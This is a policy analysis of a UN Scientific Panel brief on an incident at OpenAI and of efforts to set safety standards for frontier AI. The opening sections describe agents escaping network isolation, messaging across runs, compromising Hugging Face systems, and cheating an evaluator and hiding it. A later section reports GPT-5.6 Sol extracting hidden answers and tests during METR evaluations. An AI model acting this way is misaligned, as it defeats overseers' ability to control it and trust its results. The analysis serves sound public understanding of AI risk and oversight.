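The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes an incident that took place from May to July 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. By its account, the agents got around the limits on their network access and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, all without a human directing the individual steps. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more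 than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, The Record reported.

In the brief, the Panel distinguishes misalignment from an ordinary malfunction. Making a system more competent usually reduces its random mistakes, but a misaligned system's actions work together towards a goal that conflicts with what the user wants, so a more competent system pursues the wrong goal more effectively. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel's conclusion that the agents collectively pursued a goal "that developers had not assigned", namely cheating on the evaluation and concealing the evidence.

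According to Bengio, researchers had long warned that people could lose control when an agent has a misaligned goal, is capable of pursuing it, and is in an environment that lets it do so. All three conditions were present here. The agents' goal was to cheat, they had the hacking skills that OpenAI was training and testing, and several layers of protection, from network isolation to monitoring, failed at once.

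The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. OpenAI did stop the agents, so the Panel treats the incident as a warning of one possible route to loss of control. The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws two lessons, which call for different remedies. The immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practice failed, which better isolation and monitoring could correct. The second, which the Panel called the "more insidious and grave concern" in its press release, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly violate safety instructions. If so, future agents may understand the safeguards and plan around them.

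An earlier analysis by Küsters for the think tank cep, *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face*, has a different emphasis. He considers the incident a textbook case of reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. He sees the real source of risk as the freedom to act that people give a model, not the model itself, which would mean that a developer could avoid much of the danger by granting its agents less freedom.

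The incident cannot settle this, since the bad goal and the weak environment occurred together. It also took place in an unusual setting, an evaluation of the agents' hacking skill, and Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* points out that the lack of guardrails was deliberate. An agent that books flights might never behave this way. Still, nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to cheat or to hide it, and it is hard to explain why they did by poor isolation alone. The Panel's deeper concern seems justified, but one incident is weak evidence for a general claim about how companies train agents.

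### Who established the facts

The Panel says its brief draws on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR, and wider research. OpenAI is the primary source for what the agents did. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to a highly capable research model that it uses only internally, and says a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because they do not have the research model.

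Three outsiders got a closer look. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days in total, according to their summary, which is reproduced in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026). They stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing further that was important to their conclusions. Their investigation is valuable, but six days is a short time for 70,000 messages and files, and they worked at the company they were investigating.

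Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, provides a separate check because it has its own records and no reason to protect OpenAI. Its security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. These records can confirm that someone broke in and what they reached, but they cannot show why the agents did it or what they wrote to one another. The evidence is therefore weaker for the agents' goals and concealment, which matter most to the Panel's argument, than for the break-in itself.

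OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters that OpenAI still had not disclosed. The Panel released an unedited advance version of its brief less than four weeks later, which is very fast for an international body. Most of the delay since May came before the Panel had any published findings to read.

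The Panel added its own interpretation. It related the incident to research on misaligned agents, explained how training can produce such behaviour, and observed that failures can cross borders while no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The Panel does not report having examined the logs or the internal model itself, so it would have had little chance of noticing if METR's team had misread the agents' messages. Guterres responded to the brief by encouraging experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage further. This could give the Panel better information next time, but only if the laboratories choose to share it.

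### Findings that sound like advice

At the July launch, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. An AFP reporter argued that the IPCC had once confined itself to explaining climate science, and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different, and "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He left the choice of policy to the Global Dialogue. Ressa thought this restraint made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

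The Panel does not always follow its own rule. In the preliminary report, it writes that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". In the chapter on human rights, it says "the most urgent governance shift required" is to regulate the systems behind online persuasion instead of individual posts. Ressa called this the strongest directional claim in the report. The Panel also describes a platform based at the United Nations as "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. This advice is awkward because the UN created the Panel.

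Bengio's distinction is a reasonable test. A finding such as "outsiders cannot check most developers' safety claims" is true or false whatever a government wants, but "legal incentives are needed" depends on how much the reader values safety compared with speed or commercial freedom. The Panel could have avoided most of these lapses by stating the aim first, as in "a government that wants safer chatbots will probably need to change companies' incentives." Though small, the lapses give a hostile government an easy reason to call the whole report political.

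An appeal to the precautionary principle would be harder to classify as assessment or recommendation. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. It combines a point about evidence with a decision about who should bear the risk. In its press release on the September brief, the Panel makes only the point about evidence, when it declines to treat uncertainty as reassurance, and this is still an assessment. Telling developers to hold back until someone proved their agents safe would be a recommendation. The Panel could, however, describe precaution as one option with its costs and benefits, as it says the brief does for practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity.

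Many readers will have missed the difference. The UN's own news service ran the story under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, which Global Issues (2026) reproduced. Hindustan Times wrote that the UN had "called for a comprehensive review of the technology" and that AI safety "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue". The Panel had written only that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security". But the Panel contributed to the confusion by using "collective security", the usual name for the system in which the Security Council acts against threats to peace. The press release also quotes Qinghua Lu, an Australian member of the Panel, as saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

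### The older report with the same chair

When the Panel began its work, governments already had another scientific assessment of AI, the International AI Safety Report. The UK government commissioned it, and Bengio also chairs it. An international panel of experts oversees the report, and the UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, appeared in February, the same month the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel.

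Both groups review existing research, but the older report covers only the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks. The Panel covers much else, such as AI's benefits for farming and the thousands of languages that current models serve badly. The older report's contributors come from universities, think tanks and safety organisations, including Concordia AI in Beijing. They had more time than the Panel, which wrote its whole report in about six weeks, while their planning phase alone ran from February to July 2025.

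On frontier AI, the Panel's report overlaps heavily with the International AI Safety Report. The Panel took the evidence dilemma from that report and cites it often, on subjects from independent testing to open models. The reference list contains it twice, as numbers 10 and 21. The two reports also share a chair and many sources, and the later one partly repeats the earlier, so a government should not count their agreement as two independent confirmations.

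Bengio, the older report's chair, also anticipated the September problem. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) reports that, at a February session on the report, he identified as a key emerging risk the rise of autonomous agents that have access to credentials and the internet and interact with one another. The incident at OpenAI began about three months later.

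For technical detail on frontier models, a government would probably do better with the International AI Safety Report. The Panel has more standing because the General Assembly appointed its members, who come from 37 countries, many with hardly any AI industry. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the true value of the Panel's report is that experts from different countries and disciplines reached a high degree of consensus so quickly. The commentary describes the result as a template for the Global Dialogue to expand and revise. The International AI Safety Report could not easily serve that role because it was commissioned in London.

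According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the Panel's next annual report should appear in time for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Until then, the Panel can respond to events only through briefs. In July it announced plans for briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Its first brief instead covered a more urgent topic raised by the agents at OpenAI. At the end of September, the Panel's website listed no other briefs.

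## What a safety standard for frontier AI has to specify

A safety standard would turn warnings like the Panel's into a rule that developers can follow and outsiders can check. At its core, such a rule requires a developer to take certain precautions if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. The standard has to specify which models it covers, how to measure what they can do, how much ability triggers the precautions, what the precautions are, how to grade an incident when the precautions fail, and who may audit the developer. Measurement is the hardest part, because testers can get very different numbers from the same model.

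### Coverage, safeguards and incidents

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as its main test for which models to cover. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers can estimate this figure before training ends, and it is hard to dispute. But it is a rough guide to danger, because developers can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or giving it better tools.

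The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, instead defines frontier AI by capability, without a fixed compute threshold. Capability is closer to what a regulator cares about, but a developer would have to test a model to find out whether testing was required. It probably makes most sense to require testing above a compute threshold, then use the capabilities found to decide what happens next.

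The safeguards have to start well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse once customers have access. The Hugging Face break-in happened during training and testing, so a standard that applied only from release would not have covered it. Safeguards also cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which a competitor without such monitoring would avoid.

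A severity scale sets out which incidents developers should report and how quickly. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how developers can comply with the AI Act, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The deadlines are presumably shorter for harms that could spread faster.

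Near misses are harder to grade. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, but a government review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* This incident would rank low on a scale of harm but much higher on a scale of how far the agent exceeded its permissions, which a regulator needs to know to prevent the next incident. The World Internet Conference report defines an AI incident by consequences such as injury or property loss, which would exclude some near misses. The report separately calls for countries to share near misses, but it found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for doing so.

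### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. From the results, METR estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person ten hours. The ten hours refers to the person's working time, not to how long the model can run.

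In June 2026, METR (2026) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

Suppose a standard required stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, about one working week.

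| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes, but very uncertain |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model fell short of OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement.

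The right way to score cheating depends on the danger in question. An employer who wants working software would count a cheat as a failure, but for a regulator worried about cyberattacks, finding and exploiting a bug in the test environment is close to the ability that the test should detect. If cheating always counted as failure, a model that broke the rules more often could get a lower score and weaker safeguards. Counting it as success can make the score too high, because a model that copies the answer to a week-long task has not shown that it can do a week's work. A standard would do better to require all three figures and to treat a high rate of cheating as a reason by itself for stronger safeguards. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect this rate, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

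### A score of 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. To play, a model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed.

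GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the first harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the second, at about $19,000. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% with the second harness. In July, OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an older model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but safety tests of agents also need a harness. With a threshold of 80%, Astra would be below it in one harness and above it in the other. According to ARC Prize, the first result shows how models compare under identical minimal conditions, and the second shows how well a model performs with the tools its maker built for it. A safety threshold should normally rest on the second kind of result, because a determined attacker will use whatever setup works best. But that kind is harder to check,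 because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

The two are also easy to mix up. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. A regulator who compared two companies' self-reported scores could easily do the same.

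Besides a number, a threshold therefore has to specify the harness, the computing budget, how cheating is treated and what happens when the result is uncertain. OpenAI faced that last problem with Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's highest cyber level, and it confirmed this only on 1 September, after more tests. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious trigger, but a standard that applied it mechanically would catch almost everything. METR's middle estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol has an upper bound of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, and few thresholds would be higher than that. A workable rule might impose temporary safeguards at the first serious doubt and give the developer a deadline to resolve it.

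### Who may audit

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets stricter conditions. Under these conditions, evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose what access they had. Frontier companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. METR disclosed its access, but a report that needs the developer's approval arguably fails the condition on editorial control.

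A standard could adopt most of these conditions without much technical difficulty. Finding independent auditors is a bigger worry, because many people who know how to test frontier models have probably worked for the companies that build them. Full publication is also not always safe. Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold details such as datasets on cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

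### Three companies' thresholds for cyberattack

Without a common standard, each developer sets its own thresholds. OpenAI has two for cyberattack, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing the individual steps. Astra was the first model to meet this description. The High threshold depends on how far a model automates cyber operations. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls this criterion vague and points out that AI could help human hackers enormously before it automated their work.

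Google DeepMind puts more weight on that boost. In the 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the critical level for cyber if it helped attackers enough to cause severe additional harm. In April 2026 the company added an earlier stage, the Tracked Capability Level. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical. The update also raised the security required for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

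Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold. The policy changes listed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) include new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, but none for cyberattack. The company instead relies heavily on controlling who can use its models and for what purposes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access for vetted users, the highest for organisations that test systems such as power grids.

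Ratings under these schemes can't be converted into one another. OpenAI's second threshold, "Critical", concerns what a model can do largely alone, whereas Google DeepMind's critical level concerns how much it helps people, so a model could reach one and not the other. A Critical rating also does not prevent a model's release. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber with that rating to a small group of vetted customers, after the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

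Anthropic's tiers show that a standard also has to specify whether a threshold measures a model with or without its safeguards. The company gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. Under the safeguards for ordinary users, Anthropic's filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded under the safeguards for the lowest tier, and 34 under those for the middle tier. Biometric Update describes a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University to rate a model as the developer deploys it. This makes sense for deciding who can buy access. But someone who stole the model would not have to keep Anthropic's filters, so how securely to store it should depend on its abilities without them.

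### What the safety institutes found when they tested together

Governments can rely on a common threshold only if different testers get roughly the same result. The international network of AI safety institutes first tried this on a very easy case. In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same primary-school maths problems. Their results differed by more than five percentage points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After sharing code and reading each other's logs, the teams traced the gap to how they extracted answers from the model's output and how much text they let it produce. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the other two.

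On a reading test, the highest and lowest scores differed by over nine points because of deliberate choices. The Americans, who had spent more time optimising their instructions to the model, got the highest score. Debugging could not resolve the difference because nobody had made an error.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, designed to show whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. In English, agents behaved safely in only about 40% of cases. The network had recorded pass rates of up to 99% in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, though the models and topics were different.

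The institutes also had two AI models grade the agents' behaviour. These judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and they were too lenient in most languages. This matters for a standard because human grading is slow and expensive, and many tests now rely on AI judges. In a separate set of hacking tests, agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

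The exercises were small, and the institutes were more interested in methods than in scores. But if three well-funded institutes can disagree by five points on primary-school maths, a standard has to specify the code and settings as well as the benchmark and pass mark.

In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, and the United States does not appear among the participants in the second and third exercises.

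The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a sensible answer to the harness problem, which is that testers should always score outputs in the same way but may adapt the instructions and settings to each model to find the most it can do. The document leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and how a model tends to behave, which are the tests a frontier standard needs most. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. The members plan to work on agents next.

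### What existing instruments leave out

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, specifies how an organisation should manage its AI: who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what records it keeps. Auditors can certify a company against it. But a certified company could still release a model that writes working exploits, because the standard contains no tests of models and sets no limit on their capabilities.

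The EU Code goes much further on frontier models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models for the federal government. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has drafted guidance on automated tests, and NAAIMES based much of its own guidance on that draft.

| Part of a standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU Code, safety chapter | CAISI and NIST |
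|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any AI system | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier models |
| Measurement | No model tests | Tests must be valid and reproducible | Guidance on automated tests |
| Capability threshold | None | Each company defines its own | None that binds developers |
| Safeguards | The organisation chooses | Enough to keep risk acceptable | Voluntary guidance |
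| Incidents | Internal procedures | Reporting deadlines | No general duty to report |
| Auditors | Certification bodies | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Government staff |

The most important gap is in the third row. The EU Code requires developers to define risk levels in terms of measurable capabilities but lets them choose the levels, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind can both comply with thresholds that mean different things. The Commission can object if a company's choice seems too lax, but it must argue its case without an agreed number.

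### How a voluntary standard becomes law

Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply. Other providers have to show it another way, which is likely to cost more and leave them less certain of the outcome. If European standards bodies later adopt a formal standard for these duties and the Commission accepts it, companies that follow the standard will be legally presumed to comply.

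Laws can also make a company's own promises binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California's frontier AI law requires and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. Parts of it overlap with OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so OpenAI could now be fined for breaking some commitments it first made voluntarily. That risk may lead companies to promise less.

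On 10 November 2026, Australia announced plans to legislate directly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties that frontier companies would have to meet to operate there: maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework and adapt to new rules. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide the technical expertise.

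The government has not yet published a draft law or a starting date, or decided which companies count as frontier developers, what an independent evaluation involves, what a notifiable incident is or what counts as "rapidly". A technical standard has to specify largely the same things, so Australia will need to write its own definitions or adopt someone else's. A parliamentary committee wanted to limit how the authorities could use a company's voluntary disclosures against it. The government has agreed to explore this protection, but the announcement doesn't mention it. Without such protection, companies would have a reason to keep quiet about near misses.

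### Whether formal standard-setting is too slow

An ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's top score on a hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. If a committee had chosen this exercise as its test, the test would have become nearly useless long before the standard was published. The criticism that standards take too long is therefore fair for particular tests and numbers.

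Several bodies are trying to move faster. NIST is preparing "zero drafts", nearly complete texts that it hands to the formal standards process so that committees don't have to start from nothing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, publishes guidance on how companies should think through possible cyberattacks. The ITU's security group has increased its work items on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year, and the World Bank has advised governments not to wait for standards to mature, as Biometric Update reports. The EU Code took less than a year to draft, even with hundreds of participants.

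Some parts of a standard would stay much the same for the next generation of models, such as the conditions for an independent auditor, the contents of an incident report and the rule that a tester must disclose the harness. A formal committee could write these at its usual pace, and a smaller technical group could revise the tests and thresholds in an annex every few months. Legislators may resist this because it lets the group change what the law requires without a vote, and developers would want notice before a threshold changed.

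Quick revision also has a drawback. Google DeepMind could add a new capability level within months because no one outside the company had to agree. For the same reason, OpenAI could start rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, the same month it concluded that Astra might have reached the highest level for cyberattack.

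## Standards bodies run by companies or led by the United States

The fastest way to get a common standard for frontier AI may be for AI companies to write it themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body to do this, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate their own industry. FINRA works largely because the law compels brokers to join it and a government agency supervises it, but the companies' plan includes neither compulsory membership nor government supervision.

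### How American brokers police themselves

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, licenses securities professionals, resolves disputes and monitors each day's trading for manipulation and insider dealing.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires nearly every firm that buys and sells securities for the public to join FINRA. FINRA can demand a member's records and can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules. Expulsion usually ends the firm's business, because non-members cannot legally deal with the public. Firms therefore have a strong reason to pay their fines, since refusing can lose them their membership.

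The securities industry pays for FINRA but does not have the final say over it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and a firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

### Hassabis's version for AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, applied this model to AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called on the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would have to attract top researchers and pay for large-scale tests.

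The body would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that reached certain thresholds on them as "Frontier-class". The developer would voluntarily submit the model for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and for signs that an agent deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. It would update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter. At first it would consult the frontier companies when developing the tests, but eventually it would write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

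Once the procedure had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis thinks this requirement could apply to open and closed models from any country. Models below the thresholds would be exempt. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier companies.

The voluntary stage had a precedent in an order President Trump signed on 2 June, which set up voluntary reviews before release, according to PPC Land, 17 months after he revoked President Biden's order on AI. Hassabis added an industry-funded testing body and the prospect of barring models that fail from the market. He does not say what result would count as a pass, or who would hear a developer's appeal.

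A review in the last month before release would also have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during training and testing. Hassabis wants frontier companies to have strong internal security, but he lists it among the practices the body would encourage.

Hassabis's rivals wanted different arrangements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power, from its first day, to block a release. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum like the IAEA. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis's plan still quickly won support elsewhere in the industry, including from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

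### How federal supervision dropped out

At first the U.S. administration seemed interested. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis called the administration's signals very positive and said he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, say that three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing.

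Most of what happened next is known only through unnamed sources. On 24 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were setting up an industry body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to a Chinese summary of that report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) instead attributes the draft's failure to a lack of support inside the administration, though both accounts could be true.

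OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The name, the timetable, the planned functions and the story about the White House all come from The Information's unnamed sources.

Those sources say that the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and accredit auditors. The incident rules could be especially useful. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents went beyond acceptable bounds, according to an Axios report cited in Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Without shared definitions, nobody can tell whether one company's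 agents behave worse than another's or the company counts incidents more carefully.

The working group has not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI, the federal testing centre, already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources and want to add tests. If the Authority only accredited auditors, it would learn about models mainly from the auditors' reports. Running its own tests would require expensive staff and computing power, and might duplicate CAISI's work.

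The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would set the thresholds for coverage, so its founders could have a large say in which competitors have to meet its standards, depending on membership rules the founders have not yet settled.

The group has considered Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and others for its leadership. Its list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano are both well qualified, but METR would be an obvious candidate for accreditation as an auditor, and Christiano's board seat ties him to one of the companies.

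The three companies already belong to a similar organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft to work on safety and industry standards. They want the Authority to be better able than the Forum to put standards into practice, and perhaps to take part in testing. One person who had worked on matters related to the Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern.

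The founders hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No report of a launch had appeared by 4 December 2026. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI efforts in August to become chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. The name reflects Trump's instruction to federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

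The one-page text describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work. An external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls independently, and a committee of the company's board should oversee all of this work and make sure the company fixes any problems.

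The Accord is broader than the other plans because its controls apply during training as well as deployment, and because it includes Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed the draft order. The two companies probably agreed only because the Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

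Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both report a successful audit after measuring different things. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could later become law. Developing such standards is largely the job planned for the Authority, and the companies have not explained how the two efforts would fit together.

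On 3 December the administration met the companies and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they would have to read the audit to judge it, and none of the reported terms requires a company to publish its audit.

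### What remains of FINRA without the law

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary, later a condition of US release | Membership rules undecided | Six companies signed |
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None planned | No regulator |
| Checks | Inspects and investigates members | Tests models | Undecided whether to test | Each company works with an auditor |
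| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release, once compulsory | Not set out | None |

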